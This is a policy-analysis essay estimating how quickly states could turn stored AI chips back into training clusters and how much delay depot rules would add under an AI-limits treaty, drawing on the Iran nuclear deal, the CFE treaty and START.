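Under the 2015 deal with six world powers, Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges from more than 19,000 to 6,104, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Dismantling Centrifuges, IAEA Says*. Of these, 5,060 would keep enriching uranium at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, and 1,044 would stay at Fordow, an underground plant that was to become a research center. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts more than 13,000 centrifuges removed, all of which had to be continuously monitored by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate.

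The centrifuges were stored at the enrichment site. World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants* describes workers moving them from Hall A to Hall B at Natanz. The deal therefore tested monitored storage with almost no distance between the machines and the place they had been used. It is the closest historical match to the warehouse across the car park, with the important addition of inspectors and surveillance equipment.

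Iran did move some centrifuges to another site. Fordow had 2,710 centrifuges before the deal, according to the Arms Control Association, and about 1,670 of them had to leave. *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on Iran* confirmed in January 2017 that Iran had removed the excess machines, which the deal required it to store at Natanz. Natanz is about 145 kilometers from Fordow in a straight line, farther than START's stand-off distance, but it is also an enrichment plant. A chip rule that measured distance only from the hall where the chips used to run would similarly allow them to be stored at another data center.

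Iran removed its centrifuges quickly. In the first weeks, it took out 4,112 first-generation machines at about 147 a day, and 160 of the more advanced IR-2m model at six a day. At 147 a day, removing 13,000 machines would take about 88 days, which fits the 90 days between the start of work in October 2015 and the start of sanctions relief in January 2016. The IR-2m machines may have come out more slowly because of Iran's priorities more than any difficulty, since Iran seems to have chosen to remove the older machines first.

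The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in July 2019. The fastest return to use was at Fordow, where the 1,044 remaining centrifuges were still installed. Iran's president announced on 5 November 2019 that enrichment there would resume, a truck brought uranium gas from Natanz, and the centrifuges were enriching by 9 November. Machines that are installed but idle can evidently return to use within days, even when a necessary supply has to come by road.

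Iran took months to reinstall centrifuges at Natanz. In early December 2020 it told the IAEA that it would install three more cascades of 174 IR-2m machines each. The first began enriching on 30 January 2021, about eight weeks later. By 7 March a second was running and workers had installed a third. Iran had therefore installed 522 machines in about 95 days, or five to six a day, close to the rate at which it had removed the same model. Many of these machines probably came from the store, since Iran had put about 1,000 IR-2m machines there.

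The store was on the same site, so transport can explain hardly any of those eight weeks. Workers had to prepare pipes, mount and connect the machines, and test the cascade. The dates don't show how fast Iran could have gone, because its government was raising pressure in steps to win relief from sanctions and may have had reasons to go slowly. They also don't show how much time a distant store would have added, though a day or two of driving would have been a small part of eight weeks.

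Iran left most of its first-generation centrifuges in storage and concentrated on better models. The stored machines had become less attractive over five years, and stored chips could too if production of new ones continued.

The monitoring lasted only as long as Iran allowed it. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal's extra inspection measures, and in June 2022 it had the IAEA remove cameras that the agency had installed under the deal. Inspectors could no longer say how many centrifuges Iran had or where they all were.

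### Tanks in fenced depots

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in November 1990, had the most detailed rules for removing equipment from storage. It gave NATO and the Warsaw Pact equal limits on heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each alliance could keep only part of its allowed total in active units, and any others it kept had to be at "designated permanent storage sites".

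| Equipment | Limit per alliance | Limit in active units | Most that could be out of storage at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 16,500 | 550 |
| Armored combat vehicles | 30,000 | 27,300 | 1,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 17,000 | 300 |

An alliance at its full limit would therefore have at least 3,500 tanks in storage and could remove about a sixth of them at a time.

Article X of the treaty required a storage site to have a continuous fence at least 1.5 meters high, with no more than three gates for equipment. The site could contain warehouses, garages and workshops, but no firing ranges, training areas or active units. Only guards, operators and maintenance staff could be stationed there. Each state had to give the others the site's coordinates and the number of weapons of each type inside. Tanks stored anywhere else counted as being in active units, so a state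 gained nothing by storing them at an undeclared site.

To remove equipment from storage, a state had to notify the others at least 42 days ahead. The notice had to give the number and type of weapons, the dates of removal and return, their destination, and the reason for removal. The state had to return the equipment within 42 days unless it was removed for industrial rebuilding. For repairs and maintenance, a state could remove up to 10 percent of each category at a site or 10 items, whichever was less, without notice. A site with 400 tanks could have 10 away for repair, and one with 60 could have six.

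Article X set no minimum distance between a storage site and an army base, so a tank regiment could be just across the fence, with crews able to reach the stored tanks in minutes. The only delay was legal, because a state that obeyed the rule gave the others six weeks' warning of any large withdrawal. A state that meant to attack would presumably ignore the rule, and the others would then depend on satellites or inspectors to notice tanks leaving. In terms of *W* = *T* − *d*, the rules did little to increase *T*, but they gave the others a reason to treat an unannounced column of tanks as a warning on the first day.

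No state is known to have suddenly withdrawn equipment en masse from these sites while the treaty was working. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007 and withdrew from the treaty in November 2023, after which the NATO members suspended their participation. The lack of a known mass withdrawal doesn't show that the storage rules prevented one, since the Soviet Union and the Warsaw Pact had collapsed before the treaty came into force.

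Distance mattered more outside the treaty than in it. Before signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of tanks, armored vehicles and guns east of the Urals, where the limits didn't apply. That put them well over a thousand kilometers from central Europe, but Western governments still objected, partly because the move had saved the weapons from destruction. In June 1991 Moscow promised to destroy 14,500 of them and not to form a strategic reserve from the rest.

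After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it brought thousands of tanks out of storage, some from depots in Siberia and the Far East. Trains could carry them west in a few weeks at most. But many had stood outdoors for decades and had to go through a repair plant before Russia could use them in combat. Others were useful only for parts.

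## How quickly can stored chips become a working training cluster?

A state with an idle, powered hall could probably turn 100,000 stored chips back into a full cluster in one to three and a half months, and could start training on some of them within weeks. If the hall were missing its power or cooling equipment, the work would probably take at least three months. With no hall, it would take about a year or more. These estimates are based on how long companies have taken to install new chips, because no owner is known to have stored a cluster of this size and then put it back into use.

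### The Colossus build

The best-known fast build is Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips that Elon Musk's company xAI set up in Memphis in 2024. Musk posted in early September that the cluster had come online that weekend and had taken 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024). NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the chips and the network, gave the same total and said training began 19 days after the first rack rolled onto the floor.

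The 122 days include preparing the building as well as installing the chips. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) describes the cluster as built from scratch, but xAI began with a dormant industrial building, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*. If training had begun by day 122, xAI spent at most 103 days preparing the building before the first rack arrived. The start date is a little uncertain, because counting back 122 days from 1 September gives 2 May, but Fortune reported that xAI chose the site only in June.

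The 19 days are closer to the time a stored cluster would need, but they may cover only part of the setup. Converge Digest's *xAI Activates 'Project Colossus' in Memphis with 100K H100 GPUs* (2024) quotes a separate post in which Musk announced the start of training. Neither he nor Nvidia said how many chips took part in the first run, so crews may still have been installing racks while the first ones trained.

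The expansion that followed supports a more cautious estimate. xAI doubled Colossus to around 200,000 chips in about 92 days, which is nearly 1,100 chips a day, or 15 of the 72-chip racks described earlier. Those days presumably included some work on power and cooling, so installing the chips alone may have taken less time. xAI and Nvidia both had commercial reasons to make the project sound fast, and Nvidia said in its announcement that systems of this size usually take many months to years.

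### From the crate to the first training job

When a stored NVL72 rack arrives at a hall that is ready for it, a crew checks the crate for damage, rolls the rack into place, and connects it to power, coolant and the network. Builders rarely publish separate times for these steps, but installation takes more work than it did for older equipment. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) lists 120 to 140 kilowatts of power and liquid cooling as requirements for a GB200 or GB300 rack. The crew has to fill the cooling lines and check them for leaks before switching the rack on.

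The hall's own systems also need testing, but the tests don't require the racks. Giga Energy's *How Giga Builds AI-Ready Data Centers* schedules tests of power capacity, backup supply and cooling for weeks three to five of its site work, while other crews are still connecting the fiber and generators. The owner of an idle hall could run all these tests before the first rack left storage. Doing so would shorten the breakout, and the owner could describe the work as maintenance.

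The network may be the hardest part of a cluster to get working quickly, according to *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026), which uses the term "Time-to-AI" for the period between installing the chips and running a full-scale training job. The largest clusters need hundreds of thousands of fragile optical cables. Some of them fail, and dust on a connector is enough to make a link drop in and out. The hall in the car park example would have a head start because its owner left the cables in place.

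A state in a hurry could also start training before all its network links work. When Khashab and colleagues disabled 10 percent of the links in a test cluster, its bandwidth fell by about 11 percent. These are Nvidia's results for its own product, on about 480 chips, but they suggest that an owner could switch off the bad links and repair them after training begins.

Next, technicians load matching firmware and drivers, which they can do on many machines at once, and test each node (one server in the rack, with four chips in this generation). *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an acceptance test of 2 to 2.5 hours for every node that joins a cluster or returns from repair, with further tests on whole racks for GB300 clusters. Our example's 100,000 chips would make 25,000 nodes. At 2.5 hours per node, testing would take about seven years one node at a time, or 2.5 hours if all were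 tested at once. In practice, a crew would test each rack as soon as it had power and cooling, while other crews brought in the next.

Passing the tests doesn't guarantee that the cluster works. *Guard* (2026) describes nodes that pass the usual checks but then run slowly in a long training job, delaying the nodes waiting for them. In *SIGMA* (2025), an account of training on newly introduced accelerators, many jobs failed within 5 to 20 minutes, often before any computation had begun. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, describes fixing badly seated cables and software that listed the nodes in the wrong order.

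Replacing faulty parts can take longer than installing the chips did. *SAKURAONE* (2026) recorded 13 faults in its cluster's first month of full operation, five in the second and three in the third. Three of these 21 faults required replacement parts from the vendor, which took days to weeks to arrive. A state with a large reserve could take parts from stored racks instead. Its chips would also have run before, so the weakest might already have failed. However, packing and moving could loosen cables or damage connectors.

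The OLMo team found the hardware vendors' help indispensable. A state breaking an agreement might not get that help if its chips came from a company in a rival country. But engineers who had run the same machines for years before the withdrawal would need less help than a team new to them.

### How the steps add up

Since crews can work on many racks at once, the total time depends mostly on how many they finish each day. Let *N* be the number of racks, *r* the number installed per day, and *m* the days needed at the end to test the last racks and get the whole cluster running one job. Then, in a hall that is ready on the first day,

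*T* ≈ *N*/*r* + *m*

The example has about 1,390 racks. At the pace of the Colossus expansion, 15 racks a day, installing them takes 93 days. If xAI did place all of its first 100,000 chips in 19 days, its crews installed the equivalent of 73 such racks a day. Assuming ten days for *m*, the total is 29 to 103 days. More crews would raise *r* until the site became too crowded or ran short of plumbers and electricians. A distant depot would lower *r* only if it sent out racks more slowly than the crews could install them.

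The cluster would also become useful before it was complete. After 30 days at the slower pace, the hall would have 450 racks, or 32,400 chips. How soon the owner could use them depends on the network. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) explains that Google's TPU v3 systems could not run until all 1,024 chips and their cables were installed and tested. From TPU v4 on, optical switches let Google put each rack of 64 chips into service as soon as it was ready. With chips like these, other parties shouldn't assume they have until the last rack is installed to respond.

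### Do modular racks make it faster?

Modular racks probably save time in a hall designed for them. Much of the wiring between chips is inside the rack, so a factory can connect and test it before delivery. Supermicro, a server maker, advertises complete clusters, already tested together, that the customer only has to connect to power, network and cooling. It says it can make 5,000 racks a month, so the example's 1,390 racks would take about eight days. Storing whole racks in a depot would keep most of this advantage, while loose chips would still need a lot of assembly.

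Public accounts of rack-scale builds seldom separate installation from construction. CoreWeave received the first GB300 NVL72 racks in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's newest top-tier AI supercomputers deployed for the first time*. The fall in CoreWeave's delivery-to-use time that year could mean that whole racks are quicker to install, that the company's halls were ready sooner, or that its crews had more practice. By September 2025 Colossus had about 30,000 GB200 chips alongside its older ones, but xAI gave no separate installation time for them.

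Whole racks are also easy to redirect. DatacenterDynamics' *Lambda installs GB200 NVL72 rack at hydrogen-powered data center* reports that the cloud company Lambda put a GB200 rack into a small working data center, although the builder had planned to use the rack at a new site in Texas. That was a single rack, but stored racks could just as easily go to a different hall from the one they came from.

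However, fewer buildings can take the new racks. Fusion Worldwide's *The Real Bottleneck in AI Infrastructure Isn't the GPU* lists 30 to 40 kilowatts for a rack of Hopper chips (the H100's generation), 120 to 132 for Blackwell and 180 to 220 for the newer Vera Rubin. Cooling built for 10-kilowatt racks can't be upgraded to handle 60 kilowatts without a fundamental redesign, according to CUDO Compute's *AI hardware installation & maintenance*, and an old floor may not be designed for the weight. A hall emptied of Hopper racks would therefore be little immediate use for stored Blackwell racks, even if its total power supply were large enough.

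Anthony (2026) reports in *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites* that SambaNova sells air-cooled racks for existing telecom and shared data centers because new data centers take too long to build. These racks are meant more for running finished models than for training new ones. But if similar racks became common for training, a state could install stored chips in many more ordinary buildings.

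### Why a powered hall resembles a missile launcher

Stored chips need an empty powered hall, much as stored missiles need an empty launcher. Like a silo, the hall stays in place when its contents are removed. Its power and cooling limits restrict which equipment it can hold, much as START restricted launchers by banning any that could fire another type of missile without conversion.

Halls are also easier to find than stored chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* identifies AI data centers in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. A warehouse full of crated racks needs none of these. But satellite images don't show how many racks are inside a hall, so inspections or power readings would still be needed to establish whether it was empty.

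New START limited missile launchers, loaded or empty, which suggests a similar limit on powered data center halls, whether or not they contain chips. Suppose an agreement let a state run 500 megawatts of AI chips and keep 550 megawatts of powered halls. However many chips it had in storage, and however far away they were, it could add only 50 megawatts' worth, or about 26,000 GB200 chips, before it had to build or refit a hall.

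The comparison is weaker in that a silo has no peaceful use, whereas a hall can house ordinary servers for banking or video. A state might fill its halls with such servers and say that the halls were no longer available for AI. If it could remove those servers in a week, the halls would be only slightly less ready than empty ones. Inspectors would therefore need to check the power and cooling still in place as well as the equipment on the floor.

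### Chips without power

The largest cloud companies already have chips that they can't run. In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that the company's problem was that he might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", rather than a shortage of chips, according to Redmondmag's *Generation AI* (2025). He said he lacked "warm shells", which Techzine's *Satya Nadella* explains as empty data center buildings that already have power and other infrastructure. Nadella didn't say how many chips were idle, so his remark doesn't show how large the problem is.

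Amazon's position in 2026 is better documented. The company expected to receive about $5 billion of GB300 racks in August and another $3 billion or so each month after that, according to internal emails described in TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026). It was putting some of them in warehouses because some US sites lacked the power to run them. Colossus 2's estimated capital cost works out to about $83,000 per chip, and at that rate $5 billion would buy about 60,000 chips. The true number may be higher because the Colossus 2 estimate covers more than racks.

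Amazon's intended data centers had room for more racks but not enough electricity to switch them on, according to Wallstreetcn's *媒体爆料* (2026), a Chinese account of the same reporting on the Amazon documents. Amazon replied that it normally keeps hardware near the site where it will be used until power is available, and called this "best business practice". A strict depot rule would forbid this, but it would add little delay for chips that are only waiting for electricity, because the racks couldn't run even if they were next door.

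Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in an interview that the company has to invest in a building two years ahead but buys servers and network equipment only months ahead (凤凰网, *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元，砸2200亿美元仍无法满足需求*, 2026). Because of this gap, a late power connection can leave a company with racks and nowhere to run them. Jassy added that a company could choose not to buy the servers if it found it didn't need the building, which may explain why most firms prefer to commit to the building first.

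The shortage goes well beyond Amazon. Morgan Stanley expects that by 2028, US data center developers will lack about a third of the electricity needed to run the chips it forecasts will be sold. 卜's *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用* summarizes that forecast and other figures from a Bloomberg column. Work had not begun on half of the large data center projects announced in 2026, and AI companies held nearly $350 billion of assets not yet in use. Unfinished buildings also count as assets, so that total doesn't measure idle chips alone.

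A cap on running chips could reverse today's shortage of powered halls, which exists because owners are adding chips faster than halls. Chips withdrawn under a cap would leave behind halls of the right type, with working power and cooling. Each withdrawn chip would free one place, which the owner could fill with a stored chip or a newly delivered one that had been waiting for electricity. Evidence from 2026 that halls are scarce therefore doesn't show that stored chips would be hard to reuse, but it is a reason to watch what happens to the emptied halls.

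Because electricity is so valuable, the owner of an empty data center hall would have good reason to start using it again. If the owner instead kept the power connection and paid for the hall to stay empty, other governments might reasonably ask why.

### Three starting points

The likely rebuilding time depends much more on the state of the hall than on how fast the installation crew works. The figures below are rough estimates for 100,000 chips in complete racks. They leave out transport from a depot and assume that the owner has enough workers and money.

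| Starting point | Work needed | Time to a full cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Idle powered hall that fits the racks | Install, connect and test | 1 to 3.5 months |
| Hall without its power or cooling equipment | Refit the hall, then install | 3 months to over a year |
| No hall | Find power, build, then install | About 10 months to over 3 years |

The estimate for a stripped hall is based on two fast cases. xAI took 122 days to convert a building and fill it with chips, and Giga Energy says it can complete its main construction phase in as little as eight weeks, compared with 12 to 18 months for conventional building. Eight weeks of refitting plus a month of installation would take about three months if the transformers, pumps and chillers were already on hand. If the owner had to order them during a shortage, the work could easily take more than a year.

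What happens to equipment removed from a data hall would matter as much as its removal, because a hall could be refitted quickly if its coolant pumps were only in the next building. A rule for chips might therefore have to cover pumps and transformers, much as START covered loading equipment.

A state with no hall would need about ten months on Giga Energy's full schedule, though that is a builder's promise and not a typical result. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives Epoch AI's range for gigawatt-scale US sites as just over one year to about 3.6 years from construction to operation. The example needs only about 190 megawatts, so it should fall toward the quicker end. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), which followed 138 projects by satellite, found that timelines had become five months shorter for projects that break ground.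 Many planned projects don't break ground, and leaving them out of the average makes building a hall look more certain than it is.

### What storage does to the chips

Little has been published on how AI chips age in a warehouse. A chip that is switched off avoids the heat and electrical stress of constant use, so a few years in a dry, clean warehouse probably do it little harm. Moisture, leftover coolant and dirty optical connectors seem more likely to cause problems than the processor itself. Amazon's willingness to leave billions of dollars of racks in warehouses suggests that it doesn't expect much damage over months, but that isn't evidence of how the hardware would hold up over a decade.

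Testing the chips when they came back would find some of the damage. Google's Ironwood chip has a built-in self-test that checks for hidden faults at the factory and again in the data center, according to Jouppi and colleagues. An owner could test a sample of racks during storage only if the depot had power, and a declared depot would deliberately have no means of running them.

Obsolescence is easier to measure. By Google's figures, an Ironwood system from 2025 does about 5.6 times as much computing per watt as a TPU v5p system from 2023, counting 8-bit operations on the newer machine. An owner with one powered hall would want to fill it with the newer chips, and the older ones might never leave the depot. Iran similarly chose to leave most of its first-generation centrifuges in storage.

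That choice exists only while newer chips are available. Where computing is scarce, old chips keep their value. According to Wallstreetcn, a Goldman Sachs trader wrote in October 2026 that even the A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, still rented for a respectable price.

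## How much delay would a depot away from the data center add?

Distance alone would add about a day to the return of 100,000 stored chips, which would otherwise take a month or more. A notice period or a cap on daily departures could add weeks or months, but only while the owner obeys the rule or someone can physically stop the owner from emptying the depot. If the owner has no data center hall ready, even those rules may add no delay, because the chips would arrive long before there was anywhere to put them.

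### A model of the delay

A state can prepare a hall while its chips are on the road, so the two delays overlap. Five quantities are enough for a simple model:

- *H*: days until the hall is ready for its first rack
- *N*: racks to install
- *q*: racks the crews can install per day (the formula in the previous section called this *r*)
- *D*: days of notice and travel before the first rack arrives from the depot
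- *r*: the release rate, meaning the most racks that may leave the depot in a day

If the chips are next door to the hall, the completion time is

*T* = *H* + *N*/*q*

With a depot rule, it is

*T* = max(*H* + *N*/*q*, *D* + *N*/min(*r*, *q*))

The first term inside the brackets is the completion time if the hall or the crews hold up the work, and the second is the completion time if the depot does. The second term uses the smaller of *r* and *q* because crews can't install racks faster than the depot releases them. Both formulas leave out final testing, which takes the same number of days with or without a depot.

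This example assumes that crews install 100,000 chips in 72-chip racks, or 1,389 racks, at 50 racks a day. That is between the 15 a day of the Colossus expansion and the 73 a day implied by the fastest reading of the first Colossus build. The other inputs below are also assumptions.

| Depot rule | Days to finish, hall ready now | Days to finish, hall ready in 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 208 |
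| One day's travel | 29 | 208 |
| One day's travel and 30 days' notice | 59 | 208 |
| One day's travel and 20 racks a day | 70 | 208 |
| One day's travel, 30 days' notice and 20 racks a day | 100 | 208 |
| One day's travel and 5 racks a day | 279 | 279 |

If the hall is ready, travel adds one day, travel and notice together add 31 days, and a release rate of 20 racks a day adds about 43 days. If the hall needs 180 days of work, none of these adds any delay. A release rate would then add delay only if it were six racks a day or fewer.

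The delay depends on how fast the crews work. At 15 racks a day, the job takes 93 days without a depot, and a depot that releases 20 racks a day adds no delay because the crews are slower than the depot. At 73 racks a day, the job takes 19 days without a depot, and the same release rate adds 51 days. A release rate below the crews' speed therefore sets the finishing date no matter how much faster the crews could work, which would help other governments that didn't know the crews' speed.

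### Trucks and kilometers

If a crated rack weighs 1.5 tonnes and a truck carries 20 tonnes, each truck could take 13 racks, and the whole cluster would fill 107 trucks. For a particular model, the manufacturer's shipping weight should replace the 1.5-tonne figure. If the carrier would take only six racks at a time, to protect them from knocks, the cluster would need 232 truckloads. Keeping up with crews who install 50 racks a day would require four 13-rack loads a day.

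A truck traveling at 50 kilometers an hour would cover START's 100 kilometers in two hours, adding about 0.3 percent to a 28-day installation. To add 50 percent, or 14 days, a truck covering 500 kilometers a day would have to travel 7,000 kilometers, which is much farther than the drive across the United States.

A state could mostly make up for a longer journey by using more trucks. If the depot were 1,000 kilometers away and each round trip took four days, 16 trucks could deliver four loads a day. With four trucks, the state would deliver one load a day and finish after about 109 days. Distance would then limit deliveries much as a release rate would. The same might be true for nuclear warheads, which need special convoys. But racks can travel by ordinary freight, and a state with $8 billion of chips in storage could presumably obtain 16 trucks.

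### Notice periods and release rates

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by MIRI researchers, would require a state to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, at home or abroad, and to wait for approval from the treaty's technical body. Inspectors could watch the move. With a day's travel, *D* would be 15 days. A state would also be expected to give 12 months' notice before leaving the agreement. If it did so and left its chips in place until the year was up, *D* would be about 366 days, and the notice would matter far more than anything else in the model.

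A state that has decided to break a cap on running chips has little reason to honor a notice period on moving them. It can send the trucks on the first night, so *D* falls back to one day and *r* rises to whatever the trucks can carry. The 31-day and 43-day delays in the table both become one day. Sending the trucks unannounced would still violate the notice rule.

A state might be able to get chips out of its depots without breaking the rules. The MIRI draft allows emergency transfers for safety or security, with notification as soon as practicable, and a government in a crisis could easily call its situation an emergency. If the rule copied START's 30-day limit on transit, a state moving 20 racks a day between depots could lawfully have 600 racks, or 43,200 chips, in trucks at any moment. A two-day limit would cut that to 40 racks.

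Write-offs could also remove chips from a depot's records while the chips still exist. Scher and colleagues would count broken and surplus chips as working until the technical body certifies their destruction, and a depot rule would need a similar requirement.

A warehouse building would do little to limit how fast racks could leave. A single loading bay that handled a rack every half hour would pass 48 racks in 24 hours, almost as many as the crews in the example could install, and workers could cut another door in the wall in a day or so. An old mine with one hoist would be harder to enlarge. If the hoist took an hour per rack, only 24 racks could leave each day, and digging a second shaft would probably take longer than emptying the mine through the first. However, few owners would want to store several billion dollars of electronics in a mine.

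### Who holds the keys?

If the owner's officials hold the keys, the depot's rules work only as long as the owner chooses to follow them. Giving foreign inspectors a second key would help less than it seems to, because the depot would still be on the owner's soil, with the owner's police outside. Soldiers could break a lock in minutes, and inspectors could do little except report it. The owner could also order the inspectors' cameras removed, as Iran did.

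After a seizure, the time needed to empty the depot would depend on trucks, forklifts and loading bays. A state that had quietly assembled 107 trucks might clear the building in a night or two, much faster than crews could install the racks. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in keeping chips in a few known places, because other states could disable them more easily and that prospect might deter a breakout. That advantage would shrink as soon as the trucks had scattered.

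Storage in a third country would make the limits harder to ignore, because the owner could recover its chips early only by persuading the host country or attacking it. A 30-day notice period might then actually delay the owner by 30 days. Scher and colleagues mention putting key AI infrastructure in countries that could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement, though their draft doesn't require this. They also mention shared kill switches and chip licenses, which would work wherever the chips were.

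A host would be hard to find, because it might want to use the chips itself and each side would have to trust it to resist pressure from the other. Having the United States and China store each other's chips would be worse, since either could add the other's reserve to its own in a crisis. The United States also restricts exports of these chips to China.

### Storing switches, power and cooling units apart

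START limited loading equipment as well as spare missiles because, according to *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, rapid reload needed both. Similarly, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes fast connections between chips as essential for training frontier models with current methods. A rule could therefore put network switches in one depot and racks in another.

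If the parts are split between two depots, each a day from the hall, trucks can leave both on the same morning and the first complete set still arrives after a day. Separate storage would cause a longer delay if somebody else controlled one of the depots, or if refitting the parts took a lot of work.

A cap on parts would be closer to what START did with transporter-loaders. Let *P* be the number of chips that the available switches, power units and cooling units can serve. The number of chips a state can add is then

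min(*S*, *E*, *P*)

where *S* is stored chips and *E* is empty places, as before. With 100,000 stored chips, 100,000 empty places and parts for 20,000, the state could add 20,000 chips. It would have to buy or make the missing parts before it could add the rest.

How long it took to get the supporting equipment would depend on the part. Ordinary data centers also use network switches, so a state could buy extra ones or take them from other data halls. Missile loaders had no comparable commercial market. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that governments expecting a ban might stockpile computing hardware, and switches and cables would be among the easier items to store. Transformers and large cooling units are bulkier and often slower to replace.

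Because each NVL72 rack has its own internal network, removing the switches between racks would leave 1,389 separate machines of 72 chips each. They would be worse at training one large model but could still run finished models. If each rack's internal switches or power units were removed instead, no rack would work until crews refitted it. If refitting cut the crews' speed from 50 racks a day to 25, installation would take 56 days, 28 days longer. Soldiers who seized the racks could break any locks, but they would still face the extra 28 days because they couldn't refit racks faster than technicians.

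Removing equipment from the hall would raise *H* in the same way. Reconnecting the pumps would take weeks, so a one-day drive to fetch them would add little to the delay.

### How much delay would be useful?

If other governments mainly fear a newly trained model, they can also act during its training run. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) cites Meta's count of hardware failures over 54 days of training Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100 chips, so the whole run took at least that long. A 28-day installation and 54 days of training would take 82 days. A one-day drive would add about 1 percent to that, and 30 days' notice plus the drive would add 38 percent. Both percentages would be smaller for a longer run.

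Some training runs could last much longer than 54 days. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth starting:

*L* = 1/(*g*<sub>H</sub> + *g*<sub>S</sub> + *g*<sub>I</sub>)

Here *L* is in years, and the three rates are the annual growth of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. Instead of starting a run longer than *L*, a developer would do better to wait and start a shorter one with better chips, better methods and more money. Recent growth rates give an *L* of about 4.5 months. Under a strict treaty that slowed all three kinds of growth, Rahman's assumptions give 740 days, so a violator might train for as long as two years. A depot that delayed the start by a day, or even a month, would then make little difference to when the model was finished.

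The rebuilt cluster in the example would also be far larger than Meta's. If its 250,000 H100-equivalents worked as efficiently, they could match those 54 days of computing in about three and a half days. The owner might start using each rack on the day it was installed, before the cluster was complete. At 50 racks a day, the growing cluster would then do the same amount of computing within about 14 days of the first installation. Meta's whole run used roughly 38 times the computing that the MIRI draft would allow, so 54 days' worth would be far over that limit.

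On this measure, a release rate of 20 racks a day looks much weaker. It delays the full cluster by 43 days but delays that amount of training by only nine, from day 14 to day 23. The total work done by a steadily growing cluster rises with the square of time, so cutting the release rate to a quarter only doubles the time needed. Even at five racks a day, the cluster would finish that training around day 45. These figures ignore the difficulty of training on a cluster that changes size every day, so the real times would be longer.

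A state that already had the model it wanted wouldn't need a training run. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The first truckload of chips would therefore be enough to start running the model, and a release rate would limit only how many copies the state could run.

The delay can also be compared with the time governments need to notice a breakout and respond. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists breakout time among its open research questions, and there seems to be no accepted target for a depot to meet. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) offers a way to think about one, using a model in which two countries pause AI development and the one behind secretly resumes. The leader stays ahead only if detection and response together take less time than the other country needs to catch up.

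In Gan's main example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year, and 5.7 months after two years. The time shrinks because both countries' computing power keeps growing while they comply. A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months at the start of the pause. Gan took many of the inputs from a published scenario and presents them as illustrations, not forecasts. A one-day delay is less than 1 percent of any of these periods, while a 31-day delay is 8 percent of the longest and 23 percent of the shortest.

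Gan also estimates how long an agreement would remain worth keeping for both sides. In the main example it lasts until about month 19, when catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months and is shrinking by about a week per month. If a depot's delay simply added to the catch-up time, each extra day of delay would keep the agreement going for about four more days, so a month's delay would add about four months. Halving the cost of monitoring would add about 13 months. Counting the depot's full delay also overstates its effect, because the countries in Gan's model keep their computers running for permitted work, and a violator could start on those while its stored chips were in transit.

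### Several halls at once

In the example so far, every rack goes to one hall. If the owner had four ready halls, each with crews installing 50 racks a day, it could install all 1,389 in seven days, or eight with a day's travel. A release limit of 20 racks a day would still stretch the total to 70 days if it applied to all the state's depots combined. Three depots with separate limits of 20 could together release 60 a day.

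Chips split among four halls are less convenient to use than chips in one, but the inconvenience may be too small to rely on. Rahman's simulations suggest that developers could train large models across many separate sites, with some loss of efficiency.

A stand-off distance is difficult to define because a depot 100 kilometers from the data center its chips came from could be five kilometers from someone else's. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts each. The example cluster needs about 190 megawatts, so 19 sites of 10 megawatts each could hold it if they had the right cooling. Keeping depots 100 kilometers from all such sites would rule out a good deal of land in the countries with the most chips, and would still add only two hours of delay.

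### Running the chips at the depot

A state might also leave the racks in the depot and bring power to them. The model would then no longer include the journey, and *H* would be the time needed to supply the depot with electricity, cooling and a network. Doing this for the whole cluster would be a large construction job, since 190 megawatts requires a major grid connection or a field of generators. Satellites would probably detect it, since Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably show data centers above about 10 megawatts.

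Smaller conversions would be less conspicuous. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a facility of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter container with no distinctive external cooling. A single NVL72 rack is about 180 H100-equivalents, so a few racks running in the corner of a large warehouse might not be noticeable from above.

Limiting the depot's power supply would solve part of this problem. A depot with one megawatt for lighting, heating and security could run only about seven 140-kilowatt racks, or roughly 500 chips, even if it turned everything else off. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can cut the power to all the chips in a facility from a single point. If the depot were on the owner's soil, the owner would control that point and could restore the power just as easily, so a low-capacity power line would be safer than a high-capacity line that was switched off.

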